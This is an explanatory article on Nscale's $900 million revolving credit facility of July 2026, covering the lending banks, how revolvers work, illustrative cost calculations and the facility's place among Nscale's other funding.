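# Nscale's $900 million revolving credit facility of July 2026

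## What did Nscale and the banks announce?

On 7 July 2026 Nscale, a London company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power for artificial intelligence, announced that it had closed a $900 million revolving credit facility with a group of banks. Under a revolving credit facility, or revolver, banks commit to lend up to a fixed limit, and the borrower may draw, repay and draw again until the facility expires. Nscale (2026) said the facility would provide "flexible liquidity" to speed up construction of its AI data centres and its capital spending across the United States, Europe and Asia-Pacific. It did not tie the money to a particular site or customer.

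In lending, "closed" means that the parties have signed the agreement and it is in force. The $900 million is the commitment, the amount the lenders have promised to lend. The drawn amount, the part that Nscale has borrowed and not repaid, could have been anything from zero to the full $900 million when the facility closed.

The facility is debt, which means it lets Nscale borrow money rather than raise it by selling part of the company (equity). Lenders are entitled to interest and to repayment on agreed dates however the company performs, but they get no share of its success. Shareholders own part of the company, so the value of their stake depends on how it performs. They have no right to repayment, and if the company fails, they are paid only after the lenders. Issuing new shares also reduces existing owners' percentage stakes, which is called dilution. The Next Web's *Nscale closes a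 $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out* lists avoiding dilution among the deal's attractions.

A revolver lets Nscale raise money without diluting its shareholders, though it must repay whatever it draws. Investors had valued the company at $14.6 billion in March 2026. If Nscale had sold $900 million of new shares at the same price, the buyers would have owned 0.9 ÷ (14.6 + 0.9), or about 5.8% of the company, and an existing 20% stake would have fallen to about 18.8%.

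### The banks and their lawyers

Nscale named twelve banks, which together form a syndicate, a group in which each bank commits part of a single loan. Five are American (J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and KeyBank), three are Japanese (MUFG, Mizuho and SMBC), two are Canadian (RBC Capital Markets and TD Securities), one is French (Crédit Agricole CIB) and one is German (Deutsche Bank). None is British, although Nscale has its headquarters in London.

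The twelve banks Nscale named may well be the whole group, but the announcement does not establish this. Nscale introduced the names with the words "This includes", which leaves room for others. The press mostly dropped that qualification. The Next Web wrote of "a dozen banks", and The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $900 Million Credit Line to Fund AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) presents the same twelve as the full list.

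Josh Payne, Nscale's founder and chief executive, said that the facility "reflects real institutional confidence in our platform, capital structure, and team". This is the company's account of its lenders' views, and the announcement quotes no banker. The Next Web came close to agreeing with Payne, calling the list of lenders "arguably the real signal" because a syndicate like this usually forms around an established borrower rather than a two-year-old company.

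The banks' participation is some evidence of confidence in Nscale, since large banks put loans through credit committees and a dozen of them approved this one. But how much confidence a loan shows depends on its terms. A bank that lends at a high rate against chips it can seize needs far less faith in the management than one that lends at a low rate without collateral. Without the terms, the list of banks shows that they found the deal acceptable, but not much about why.

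The law firm Milbank published its own notice on the same day, saying that it had represented the lenders, or "financing sources", and the administrative agent (Milbank, 2026). The administrative agent is the bank that runs a syndicated loan for the other lenders and passes on payments and notices. Milbank did not identify the agent. Its partners Benjamin Sayagh, from Global Leveraged Finance, and Jaime Ramirez, from Global Project, Energy and Infrastructure Finance, led the work.

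Leveraged finance is lending to companies that carry a lot of debt for their size, usually on the strength of the business as a whole. Project finance is lending against a single asset, such as a power station, whose own income is supposed to repay the loan. The pairing of leveraged and project finance is only weak evidence of what secures the revolver, because Nscale is a company made up of large building projects, and its banks' lawyers would want to understand both the company and the projects whatever the collateral was. Milbank has since acted opposite Nscale again, representing the underwriters, the banks that are to sell Nscale's shares in its planned New York listing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*.

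### What Nscale left out in July

Nscale did not disclose the interest rate, the maturity (the date when the commitment ends and any remaining balance falls due), or whether there was collateral, meaning property the lenders could take if Nscale failed to pay. Outsiders in July therefore lacked most of the information they needed to judge the deal. The Next Web noted that the borrowing might be secured on Nscale's chips or its buildings, but the company had not said which, if either. The Energy Mag also reported that Nscale had withheld pricing, maturity and collateral details.

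Nscale also did not disclose how much it had drawn, what it would fund first, or how much each bank had committed. An even split among the twelve banks would be $75 million each, but banks in a syndicate often commit unequal amounts, so a well-known bank on the list may have committed a large sum or a token one.

The July announcement also does not identify the company that signed the loan or any guarantors. This matters because Nscale is a group of companies, and lenders have a claim only on those that sign or guarantee the loan. According to Rijo, a reorganisation in early May 2026 made an English company, Nscale Limited, the parent of both Nscale Global Holdings and an older Australian business, Arkon Energy Pty Ltd.

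This reticence was normal, since Nscale was a private company in July and private companies seldom publish their loan agreements. But it was already preparing to go public. It had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator on 17 February and sent amended drafts in May, June and August, so the revolver closed during that process. Nscale filed the public version, a Form S-1, on 18 September and amended it on 12 November. Most of what outsiders now know about the company comes from that document, the prospectus.

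### From bitcoin to AI

Nscale grew out of cryptocurrency mining, which uses specialised computers to earn digital coins such as bitcoin. Payne, an Australian, had founded Arkon Energy with Nathan Townsend. Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained* reports that in December 2023 Payne announced Arkon had secured $110 million to triple its US data-centre capacity to 300 megawatts and prepare an AI cloud service at its existing site in Norway. In February 2024 Arkon set out to list in Amsterdam by merging with a shell company already listed there, but the two sides called off the talks that November.

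By then the AI business had separated from the mining company. Nscale was incorporated in the UK on 29 May 2024, a little over two years before the banks signed. Mining and AI computing both need large amounts of cheap electricity, which links the old company to the new one. The May 2026 reorganisation then put the two under the same parent.

Nscale rents out time on GPUs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip on which most AI models are trained and run. Chipmakers designed GPUs to draw images, a task that breaks down into many small calculations done at once, and the arithmetic of AI models breaks down in much the same way. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs wired together in one place, along with power and cooling, and few users want to build all that themselves.

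An AI cloud company, or neocloud, mainly rents out such computing power, usually on chips made by Nvidia. The name distinguishes these firms from the older cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing of every kind. FGS Global's *Lobbying Registration* (2026), a form the Washington lobbying firm filed when it took on Nscale as a client, describes the business as "Neocloud company." Nscale calls itself a "full-stack AI cloud platform", meaning that it supplies the power, the data centre, the chips and the software together.

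The software is the newer part of Nscale's business. SiliconANGLE lists managed versions of Kubernetes and Slurm, two widely used systems for distributing work across machines, and a tool that helps developers write better instructions for AI models. In July 2026, the same month as the revolver, Nscale also announced the purchase of Anyscale, a San Francisco start-up, for $1.65 billion. Anyscale sells a commercial version of Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work across a cluster of computers.

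Nscale's revenue was $33.0 million in 2025, so the July 2026 credit limit was about 27 times the previous year's sales. Revenue is growing very fast, and Nscale expects to report $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026, along with a much larger loss, according to the November amendment cited in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026).

### Sites, customers and owners

Nscale's guide to its sites, *Infrastructure for advanced intelligence*, covers twelve locations in Norway, Iceland, Portugal, the UK and the United States. Partners run five of them. The table shows the other seven, with capacity in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), because the industry measures data centres by the electricity they can use. The capacity figures come from Nscale, except the one for Sines. *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) and *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026),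 both from the research group Epoch AI, add details on the state of the European building work. Epoch AI tracks construction partly from satellite images.

| Site | Capacity | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Glomfjord, Norway | 30 MW, expandable to 60 MW | Operating |
| Sines, Portugal | 33 MW for computing equipment (Epoch AI's estimate) | Operating, for Microsoft |
| Keflavik, Iceland | More than 4,600 GPUs | Installation due during 2026 |
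| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW, with 290 MW more planned | Under construction in August, probably for Microsoft |
| Ward County, Texas | About 240 MW, with plans for 1.2 GW | In development with a partner, Ionic Digital |
| Monarch, West Virginia | 1.35 GW at first, 8 GW or more later | First phase due by early 2028 |
| Loughton, England | Up to 90 MW | Microsoft has withdrawn |

Most of this capacity does not exist yet. According to the Chinese newspaper 证券时报's account of the prospectus, *英伟达投的AI算力公司，冲刺美股IPO*, Nscale had five data centres running and another twelve under contract at the end of August. It had about 25,000 GPUs in use, out of 461,000 in use or under contract.

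None of the twelve locations is in Asia-Pacific, one of the three regions in the July announcement. The Next Web includes Asia among the places where Nscale operates or rents space in data centres, and 证券时报 mentions plans for a site in Indonesia. But the visible building work is in Europe and the United States, so most of any money drawn seems likely to go there.

Microsoft and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, account for 85% of the value of Nscale's contracts. Anthropic is now the larger customer, but its agreement to rent capacity at Monarch was announced in August, a month after the revolver closed (杨, 2026, *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*). In July, the most prominent company linked to Monarch was still Microsoft, which had signed a letter of intent for 1.35 GW there. Nscale's customer list has therefore changed since the press reports from the week the revolver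 was announced.

Microsoft ended its agreement to be the main customer of the 50 MW facility in Loughton, England, according to Baxtel (2026), an industry directory. In October Darren Hardman, who heads Microsoft in the UK and Ireland, linked the decision to Nscale's difficulty in securing a stable supply of power, according to 金融界's *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026). That explanation is awkward for Nscale because its pitch rests on having electricity where others do not.

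The largest shareholder is Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company. Aker (2026) said in March that its holding would rise from 9.3% to about 23.9% on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares Nscale may still have to issue under options and similar rights. Aker paid for the increase partly in cash and partly with its half of a joint venture with Nscale in Norway. Later that month, Aker said it expected its holding to fall to about 22.7% once Nscale had bought American Intelligence & Power Corporation, which owns the Monarch site. The lobbying form, signed on 22 July, lists an Aker subsidiary's holding as 22.68%, so the lower figure is the better one to use. Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, is vice chair of Nscale's board.

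Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries led the March share sale. Nscale (2026) listed Dell, Lenovo, Nokia, Citadel, Jane Street and Nvidia among the other backers. Besides Aker, the prospectus shows three holders above 5%: Sandton Capital Partners, a trust linked to Payne, and Nvidia. Nvidia's shares carry no votes, but it gains if Nscale's value rises, and it also sells Nscale the chips its business depends on.

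## How does a revolving credit facility work, and what might this one cost?

A revolver is a commitment by banks to lend when the borrower asks, though the borrower may leave it unused for long periods. The Next Web compares it to a corporate overdraft. The borrowing works in a similar way, but the banks have a stronger obligation to lend. A bank can usually withdraw an overdraft at short notice and demand repayment, whereas banks providing a revolver commit for a fixed period, commonly three to five years, and can refuse a request only on grounds set out in the loan agreement. The borrower pays for this commitment even in a year when it borrows nothing.

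UKTN's *London hyperscaler Nscale secures £670m credit facility* contrasts the arrangement with a lump-sum loan, where the borrower receives all the money at the start and pays interest on all of it. The revolving facility did not require Nscale to take on the full $900 million of debt at once, according to w.media's *Nscale secures US$ 900 million funding for AI data center expansion*.

### From commitment to closing

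Syndicated loans in London and New York follow much the same steps, and Nscale's probably did too. A company that wants a revolver starts with one or a few banks, called the arrangers, and negotiates the main terms with them (the limit, length, price and any collateral). The arrangers then look for other banks to share the loan. Sometimes they underwrite it, meaning they promise the whole sum and carry the risk that nobody else joins. Otherwise they promise only their own part and their best efforts to find the rest. The borrower pays higher fees for underwriting but knows early on that it will get the money.

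Nscale did not say which banks arranged its loan or whether they underwrote it, but the order in which its announcement lists them may reflect their roles. J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, MUFG and RBC come first, not in alphabetical order. The next six, from Bank of America to TD Securities, are alphabetical, and KeyBank comes last, out of sequence. Loan announcements often list banks by rank, starting with those that arranged the loan or committed the most. If Nscale followed that custom, the first five banks led the deal, and the 12 banks probably did not commit an equal $75 million each.

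Each bank commits a stated sum. All the banks sign the same credit agreement and lend on the same terms, but each is normally responsible only for its own commitment. If, for example, twelve banks had committed $75 million each and one collapsed, the other eleven would not have to make up the difference, and Nscale could count on $825 million until it found a replacement.

Before the agreement takes effect, the borrower must give the banks a set of documents, such as board approvals, accounts, legal opinions and the paperwork for any collateral. The loan closes once the banks have received them. The fee on the undrawn part normally starts then, so Nscale has probably been paying for this credit line since July, even if it hasn't borrowed from it.

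### Drawing, repaying and drawing again

To borrow, the company sends the administrative agent a request with the amount, the date and the period for which the interest rate will be fixed. Dollar loans usually require a few business days' notice. The agent tells the other banks, each bank sends its share to the agent, and the agent pays the total to the company.

Each bank funds a draw in proportion to its commitment. A bank that has committed $75 million of a $900 million facility lends one twelfth of each draw, or $25 million of a $300 million draw. The borrower cannot choose which of the banks to borrow from, and a bank cannot lend less than its share because it dislikes a particular project. The borrower must meet certain conditions for each draw, including compliance with covenants, which are promises such as keeping a minimum amount of cash.

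Interest on a dollar loan usually has two parts. The first is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes every business day. It is based on the rates at which financial firms borrow cash overnight against US government bonds. Company loans mostly use a forward-looking version, Term SOFR, which fixes the rate for one, three or six months at a time. The second part is the margin, a percentage the banks add for the risk of lending to this borrower and for their profit. The margin may be fixed for the life of the loan or change with the borrower's debts or credit rating.

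At the end of each interest period, the company pays the interest and either repays the loan or rolls it over into a new period. It can normally repay in the middle of a period too, though it may then owe the banks a small sum. The company can borrow repaid money again under a revolver, but not under a delayed draw term loan, which also pays out in stages.

The table follows an invented borrower with a $900 million revolver through six events. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

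| Event | Drawn | Letters of credit | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan closes | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| The company draws 300 to pay for chips | 300 | 0 | 600 |
| It draws 400 to pay builders | 700 | 0 | 200 |
| It repays 500 from a new long-term loan | 200 | 0 | 700 |
| A bank issues a letter of credit for 100 | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| The company draws 350 for another site | 550 | 100 | 250 |

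Over these events the company borrows $1,050 million in total, more than the $900 million limit, although it never owes more than $700 million at once. A revolver can therefore help start more than $900 million of construction over its life, but only if the company gets other money to pay it down between draws. In the example, a long-term loan replaces $500 million of the revolver debt. Without that loan, the company could have borrowed only $200 million more after its debt reached $700 million.

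Many borrowers negotiate an extension a year or more before the facility expires and the balance falls due, and the banks may change the price or the limit when they agree to it. Some agreements also contain an "accordion", a clause that lets the borrower ask for a higher limit later without negotiating a new loan. The banks can refuse, so the possible increase is not part of their commitment. Nscale has not said whether its facility has an accordion.

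### The agent and letters of credit

Besides handling draws, the agent divides the borrower's interest payments among the lenders and records who has lent what. It also counts the lenders' votes when the borrower wants to change the loan's terms. Lenders holding more than half of the commitments can usually approve a minor waiver, but every affected lender must normally agree to a lower interest rate or a later repayment date.

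The agent does not guarantee the loan, so if one bank fails to send its $25 million, the agent does not have to cover it. The agent also does not decide alone whether Nscale has broken its promises. The choice of agent among the twelve banks therefore matters only moderately, and much less than how the commitments, and with them the votes, are divided.

The letter of credit in the table is a bank's written promise to pay a third party if the borrower does not. Data-centre developers often have to give this kind of assurance. A utility that builds a new power line to a site may want security in case the developer abandons the project, and so may a landlord who fits out a building for a tenant. A letter of credit lets the developer keep cash it might otherwise leave as a deposit, and the utility or landlord relies on the bank's credit instead.

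Many revolvers let the borrower use part of the commitment for letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a third party. A letter of credit counts against the limit because the banks might have to pay out on it, but it involves no borrowing unless the third party makes a claim. If the bank does pay, the borrower has to reimburse it, often by drawing on the revolver. Nscale has not said whether its facility includes letters of credit. If it does, much of the facility could be in use while the drawn amount stays at zero.

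### Secured and unsecured lending

If a borrower defaults, a secured lender can have the collateral sold and be repaid from the proceeds before other creditors. An unsecured lender has only the borrower's promise to repay and shares what is left with the other unsecured creditors. Collateral lowers the lender's likely loss, so a secured loan normally carries a lower margin than an unsecured loan to the same borrower.

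Much of Nscale's other borrowing is secured. Nscale says GPUs back its $1.4 billion European loan. On 31 August 2026, eight weeks after the revolver closed, Nscale (2026) announced two more secured loans, of up to $1.85 billion for Ward County in Texas and up to $1.2 billion for Madison in North Carolina. The Texas borrower is a separate company, Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV LLC, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*. An SPV, or special-purpose vehicle, is a company set up to hold one project and its debts.

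This arrangement affects anyone who lends to the parent. Suppose a project company defaults owing $1.85 billion, and its chips and equipment sell for $1.5 billion. The project's lenders take all of it. The parent gets nothing, and its own lenders get nothing either unless the project company had guaranteed their loan. If the assets sold for $2 billion, the parent would get at most the remaining $150 million.

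The July announcement is consistent with several forms of revolver, each of which would justify a different margin. The banks might be lending to Nscale's parent company without collateral, relying on its cash and access to investors. They might hold a claim on the parent's shares in its subsidiaries, or on chips and buildings not already pledged to project lenders. They might also limit each draw to a percentage of the value of eligible assets, in which case Nscale could not always borrow the full $900 million.

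Public registers can narrow this down. When a British company pledges property to a lender, it creates a "charge", which it normally has to register with Companies House, the UK's company registrar, within 21 days. Otherwise the lender may lose its priority over other creditors. In April 2026, three months before the revolver closed, Companies House's *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED* listed four charges for that group company. Three had been satisfied and no longer applied. One of those three had been held by Sandton Capital Solutions Master Fund V, which appears from its name to be a fund of Nscale's shareholder Sandton Capital Partners. The only charge still in force, from June 2025, was held by the London branch of Macquarie Bank.

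Macquarie is not among the twelve banks, and the April list predates any security Nscale gave in July. But if a British company in the group gave security for the revolver on 7 July, its register entry should have shown a new charge by about 28 July. If no charge appears there, the loan could still be secured, because an American subsidiary could have pledged its assets under American law, and that pledge would be recorded in a different register.

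### The yearly cost

A borrower pays interest on what it has drawn and a smaller fee on what it has not:

Yearly cost = D(r + m) + (C − D)f

C is the commitment, D is the drawn amount, r is the benchmark rate (SOFR), m is the margin, and f is the fee on the undrawn part, usually called a commitment fee. Banks charge this fee because they have to hold capital and liquid funds to back a promise to lend, even if the borrower never draws the loan.

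The example below assumes a SOFR of 4%, a margin of 2.5% and a commitment fee of 0.4%. These are round numbers for illustration and do not come from Nscale or its banks. With a $900 million commitment and D constant through the year, the costs in millions of dollars are as follows.

| Drawn | Interest | Fee on the undrawn part | Yearly cost | Cost as a share of the drawn amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
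| 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | – |
| 100 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 9.7% |
| 300 | 19.5 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 7.3% |
| 600 | 39.0 | 1.2 | 40.2 | 6.7% |
| 900 | 58.5 | 0 | 58.5 | 6.5% |

The last column falls because the fee is large relative to the amount borrowed when a company draws little. This doesn't make small draws a bad deal, since Nscale owes the fee on the undrawn part anyway. Its decision to draw should depend on the extra cost, r + m − f. On these assumptions that is 6.1%, or $6.1 million a year for every additional $100 million, however much the company has already borrowed.

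The annual cost depends much more on the unknown drawn amount than on the unknown margin. With the rates fixed, it ranges from $3.6 million if Nscale draws nothing to $58.5 million if it draws the full $900 million, a factor of about 16. With the line fully drawn, it ranges from $45 million at a margin of 1% to $72 million at a margin of 4%. The effect of a change in SOFR also depends on the drawn amount. A rise of one percentage point adds $9 million a year if the line is fully drawn, $3 million if Nscale has drawn $300 million, and nothing if it has drawn nothing.

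The drawn amount, D, seldom stays constant, and a borrower can save a good deal by repaying early. If a company draws $600 million to pay for chips and repays it after three months, its average drawn amount over the year is $150 million. It pays $9.75 million in interest and $3 million in fees, for a total of $12.75 million. A lump-sum loan of $600 million at the same 6.5% would cost $39 million for the year. The borrower could put the spare cash in the bank for the other nine months and earn $18 million at 4%, but the net cost would still be $21 million, about $8 million more than the revolver.

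Letters of credit add a term to the formula. Banks commonly charge the margin on them but not SOFR, because the banks have not lent any cash. If the letters total L, the yearly cost is D(r + m) + Lm + (C − D − L)f. With $300 million drawn and $100 million in letters, the assumed rates give $19.5 million for the drawn amount, $2.5 million for the letters and $2 million for the unused remainder, or $24 million in all.

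The formula leaves out the agent's yearly fee and upfront fees, which banks charge once, when the borrower signs. For a borrower that never draws, the upfront fee can be a large part of the true cost. If it were 1% of the commitment (again an assumption), Nscale would have paid $9 million at closing. Spread over a four-year facility, that would add $2.25 million a year to the $3.6 million for the undrawn line. The formula also leaves out the custom of charging 1/360 of the annual interest rate for each day of the year, which would raise the fully drawn bill slightly, from $58.5 million to about $59.3 million.

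A fully drawn line would be a noticeable but not decisive expense for Nscale, and an undrawn one would barely affect its accounts. At the assumed rates, a fully drawn line would cost about $44 million over nine months, or 14% of the $307.5 million of revenue that Nscale expects for the first nine months of 2026. That is less than 3% of the net loss for the same period, which EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) puts at $1.69 billion.

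### Revolvers at other AI companies

CoreWeave, an American neocloud that listed its shares in March 2025, is the closest comparison. It had a $650 million revolver in October 2024. It raised the limit to $1.5 billion in May 2025 and to $2.5 billion that November, when the banks also moved the maturity to November 2029. The loan is secured. CoreWeave's experience suggests that banks can enlarge a company's first revolver as it grows and publishes its accounts.

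However, the two companies were at different stages when they signed. CoreWeave had about $1.9 billion of revenue in 2024, so its $650 million line was about a third of a year's sales. Nscale's line is more than twice its 2026 revenue, even if the first nine months are scaled up to a full year. Nscale's banks were therefore relying much more on future sales, or on something else, such as collateral or the prospect of new investment. That would ordinarily lead to a higher interest margin, tighter conditions or both.

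OpenAI signed a $4 billion revolver in October 2024. CNBC reported at the time that it was unsecured, ran for three years and cost SOFR plus one percentage point, with an option to add $2 billion. Anthropic got a five-year, $2.5 billion line in May 2025. Both companies may have renegotiated since, and the rate banks charged an AI company in 2024 is not a reliable guide to rates in July 2026.

OpenAI's margin is probably a lower limit for Nscale's. When OpenAI signed, investors valued it at $157 billion, more than ten times Nscale's valuation in March 2026, and its revenue was already in the billions. Without collateral, Nscale seems unlikely to get a lower margin. At OpenAI's margin, and again assuming SOFR of 4%, borrowing the full $900 million would cost $45 million a year. Nscale would probably pay more, but how much more is unclear from this comparison. Good collateral, or a bank's wish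 to win other business from Nscale, could bring Nscale's margin down towards OpenAI's.

Nscale's line is also large relative to the company's value. It equals 6.2% of Nscale's March valuation of $14.6 billion. OpenAI's line was about 2.5% of its valuation when the line was signed, and Anthropic's was about 4% of its March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion. I would not read much into this, since lenders care more about cash and collateral than about what investors paid for shares.

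### How much has Nscale drawn?

The terms were not disclosed in July 2026, but they may have been made public since. A company that wants to sell shares in the United States has to describe its important borrowings in its registration statement and file its material contracts as exhibits. Nscale's September prospectus and its November amendment are therefore the places to look for the revolver's borrower, guarantors, collateral, margin, fee and maturity. Reports on the amendment by Dina and EconoTimes give none of these terms, but they do give Nscale's total debt, which sets some limits on the amount drawn.

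Nscale's total debt was $137.4 million at the end of June, a week before it gained access to the revolver, according to Bloomberg figures that Dina cites. By 30 September, debt had risen by about $5.38 billion to $5.5163 billion, including the part due within a year. Dina and EconoTimes both describe the September figure as preliminary, and EconoTimes adds that KPMG had neither audited nor reviewed it.

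Nscale could have reached its September debt level without drawing on the revolver. Even a fully drawn revolver would make up only 16% of that debt, and at least $4.48 billion of the quarter's increase must have come from elsewhere. Nscale had a $1.4 billion loan backed by GPUs and $790 million for Narvik, both signed before July. It added about $3 billion of secured loans in August and more than $3 billion of convertible financing, mostly debt that can turn into shares, in September. Not all of this money had arrived by 30 September, because a further $1 billion sale to Nvidia was due to close only in mid-November, but these sources could still account for the whole increase.

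The June figure also shows that a company can owe much less than it has arranged to borrow. By then Nscale had announced the European loan and the Narvik financing, with a combined limit of about $2.2 billion. If its total debt includes both, it had drawn at most 6% of that limit.

The loss figures don't show the revolver's cost either. Nscale's net loss for the nine months was about $854 million larger than its operating loss of $837.5 million, and that difference includes interest. But interest on $5.5 billion at 10% for the entire third quarter would be only $138 million, and the debt was small before July, so most of the difference must have another cause. At the rates assumed above, the revolver could have accounted for at most $15 million in the quarter.

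Nscale's cash is a better clue to whether it had drawn on the revolver. It held $3.5759 billion on 30 September, about four times the revolver's limit. A company with that much cash has little reason to draw, because on the assumed rates each borrowed dollar costs an extra 6.1% a year and earns perhaps 4% in the bank. Drawing all $900 million and leaving it there would lose about $19 million a year. The line was therefore probably largely undrawn at that date. This is far from certain, because some of the cash may have been in project companies whose lenders restrict its use, and the parent may have needed money of its own.

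## Why did Nscale want a revolver on top of its other funding?

When it signed the revolver, Nscale had already announced about $5.3 billion of other funding in less than ten months. About $3.1 billion came from selling shares. Nscale could spend that money largely as it chose, but each sale diluted the existing owners. The other $2.2 billion was borrowed for particular chips or a particular site. The revolver let Nscale borrow for the whole company, and could cover bills that fall due before a project's own loan pays out.

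Nscale has said little about its reasons. The Next Web suggests that it wanted to avoid dilution and to cover the period between a developer's spending and its first rent. Both are plausible given what Nscale's other funding could and could not pay for.

### Nscale's funding from September 2025 to September 2026

Most of the table below comes from Nscale's own announcements, including Nscale (2026), which describes the company's two American loans. The information on Narvik comes from *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026), a notice from Nscale's lawyers, Latham & Watkins. Details of the convertible notes come from Stanciuc (2026), *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*.

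| Date | Amount and type | Providers | Permitted use | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $1.1 billion Series B (shares) | Led by Aker, with Nvidia, Dell, Nokia, Blue Owl, Fidelity and others | Growth in Europe, North America and the Middle East | None |
| October 2025 | $433 million pre-Series C (right to future shares) | Blue Owl, Dell, Nvidia, Nokia and others | General growth | None |
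| February 2026 | $1.4 billion delayed draw term loan | Funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx, with other asset managers and banks | Part of the cost of GPUs in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK | GPUs |
| March 2026 | $2 billion Series C (shares), at a $14.6 billion valuation | Led by Aker and 8090 Industries | Growth in Europe, North America and Asia | None |
| By early July 2026 | $790 million project finance | Arranged by ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea, SEB and Norway's export-finance agency, Eksfin | A 108 MW data centre at Narvik | Secured |
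| July 2026 | $900 million revolver | Twelve named banks | Data centres and capital spending in the US, Europe and Asia-Pacific | Not disclosed in July |
| August 2026 | Up to $1.85 billion delayed draw term loan | Arranged by J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs | Mainly GPUs and related equipment in Ward County, Texas | Secured |
| August 2026 | Up to $1.2 billion delayed draw term loan | Arranged by J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs | Refitting a site in Madison, North Carolina, and equipping it with GPUs | Secured |
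| September 2026 | $3.36 billion convertible notes | Led by Third Point, with Nvidia, Apollo, Citadel and others | No particular project reported | Nvidia's last $1 billion is unsecured |

Nscale's funding for the year totals $12.6 billion. The individual amounts add up to $13.0 billion, but that counts $433 million twice. Nscale raised that $433 million in October through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which investors pay at once and receive shares when the company next sells some. Nscale said its $2 billion Series C in March included the SAFE money, so the round brought in about $1.57 billion of new funding.

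Even that figure is more than the cash Nscale received, because lenders had promised part of it but not yet paid it out, and some of the Series B came as land. Aker contributed $285 million in cash and land for the Norwegian data centre to that round, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025).

### What selling shares cost the owners

Aker's $285 million gave it 9.3% of Nscale, which implies that the company was worth about $3.1 billion in September 2025. At the March 2026 valuation of $14.6 billion, the same sum would have bought about 2%. The comparison is rough because the price of Aker's stake depended partly on the value of the land. Still, owners who had seen their company's value rise that fast and expected it to keep rising had good reason to borrow and delay selling more shares.

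Selling shares does make it easier for a company with heavy losses to borrow, because lenders are more willing to finance a project when shareholders' money will absorb the first losses. The revolver could let Nscale delay selling more shares, but it could not replace equity as the basis for its borrowing.

### Loans for chips and loans for a site

Under a delayed draw term loan, lenders promise a maximum sum for a stated purpose and pay it out in stages. Nscale can draw the February loan as it installs hardware, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*. The Energy Mag says lenders typically release the money in such loans when construction or equipment purchases reach agreed milestones. The borrower avoids paying interest on money it cannot use yet, and the lenders can check progress before they send more.

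A loan secured by chips is less useful for early bills, because the lender has little collateral until the supplier delivers the chips. Lenders also tend to finance only part of the price, so that the borrower loses money too if the project fails. Nscale said the February loan would pay for "a portion" of its GPU purchases, so it had to find the rest elsewhere.

The American loans suggest that the costs a loan leaves uncovered can be large. The Madison loan comes to $30 million per megawatt for a 40 MW site, while the Ward County loan comes to only $6.7 million per megawatt for about 275 MW. The sites may not be fully comparable, because the Madison loan also pays for refitting the site. The Energy Mag also reports that Nscale elsewhere gives Madison's capacity as 99 MW, which would lower its figure to about $12 million per megawatt. The Ward County loan still looks small for its site. It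 probably pays for only part of the equipment, leaving Nscale, its customers or later lenders to fund the rest.

Lenders also care a lot about who will rent the chips. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* points out that there are few good price indices for GPU rental and no active derivatives market for estimating what a used GPU will be worth. It describes lenders as relying on a customer with a strong credit rating, or on another company's promise to step in. Nscale's February loan was mainly for clusters (groups of linked GPUs) with signed customer contracts, though some of it was for clusters still in the pipeline. A company that wants to order chips before a customer signs usually has to find other funding.

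Project finance ties the money to one site. The Narvik package consists of a $725 million term loan and a $65 million revolver, according to Latham & Watkins. It also has an accordion of up to $790 million for expansion there, which the lenders have not committed to provide. Lenders in such deals usually control the bank accounts that the site's income passes through. That income covers running costs and debt payments first, and only the surplus goes to the parent. A busy data centre in Norway may therefore be slow to produce cash that Nscale can spend in Texas.

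The Next Web described Nscale's funding before the revolver as "project-by-project", citing the Narvik package as evidence. This is mostly right, although the February loan covered several clusters in four countries. Nscale went back to single-site loans in August, so the revolver had not replaced them.

### Notes that may become shares

Convertible notes begin as debt. Stanciuc reports that Nscale's will convert into ordinary shares when its listing completes, except for Nvidia's, which will convert into non-voting shares. Noteholders will get their shares at a double-digit percentage discount to the listing price. If the discount were 15% and the shares listed at $20, a holder of $100 million of notes would convert at $17 and receive about 5.9 million shares, worth about $118 million. Existing shareholders would bear the cost of the extra $18 million through greater dilution.

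The conversion price stops changing once Nscale's valuation passes $30 billion. Stanciuc adds that Nscale was reportedly seeking a valuation of up to $35 billion, and that nobody had explained whom the gap would favour. It would favour the noteholders if the conversion price stays where it would be at $30 billion. With the same 15% discount, $100 million of notes would then convert into shares worth about $137 million at a $35 billion valuation.

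The notes appeal to a company about to list because it gets the cash first and settles the share price later, but if the listing fails, they may remain as debt. Nscale (2026) announced them on 25 September, eleven weeks after the revolver closed, so they cannot explain why it wanted the revolver in July. They make Nscale less dependent on the revolver than it was then.

### What a company-wide revolver adds

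As of July 2026, the revolver was the only large loan Nscale had announced without naming a site or a set of chips it would fund. A company can typically use a revolver to pay a deposit to a chip supplier, give a utility security for a new power connection, cover an overrun at one site, or pay a builder before a project loan's conditions are met. Nscale's announced purposes are broad enough to include these uses, though the credit agreement may restrict some of them.

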